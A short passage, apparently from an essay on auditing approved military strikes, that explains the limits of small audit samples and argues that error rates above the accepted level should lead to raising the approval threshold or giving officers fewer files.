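Storing these records delays no strike, but investigating them takes analysts away from other work, and they may be unable to tell from the ruins of a house who lived there. Small samples are also imprecise. If 4.7% of approvals are wrong, an audit of 100 would find about five mistakes on average, but the number could range from one to nine by chance. An audit comes too late for the people in the strikes it examines, but it can protect others if the person who sets the threshold receives the results and has to raise it, or give officers fewer files, when the share of wrong strikes is higher than the force had accepted.
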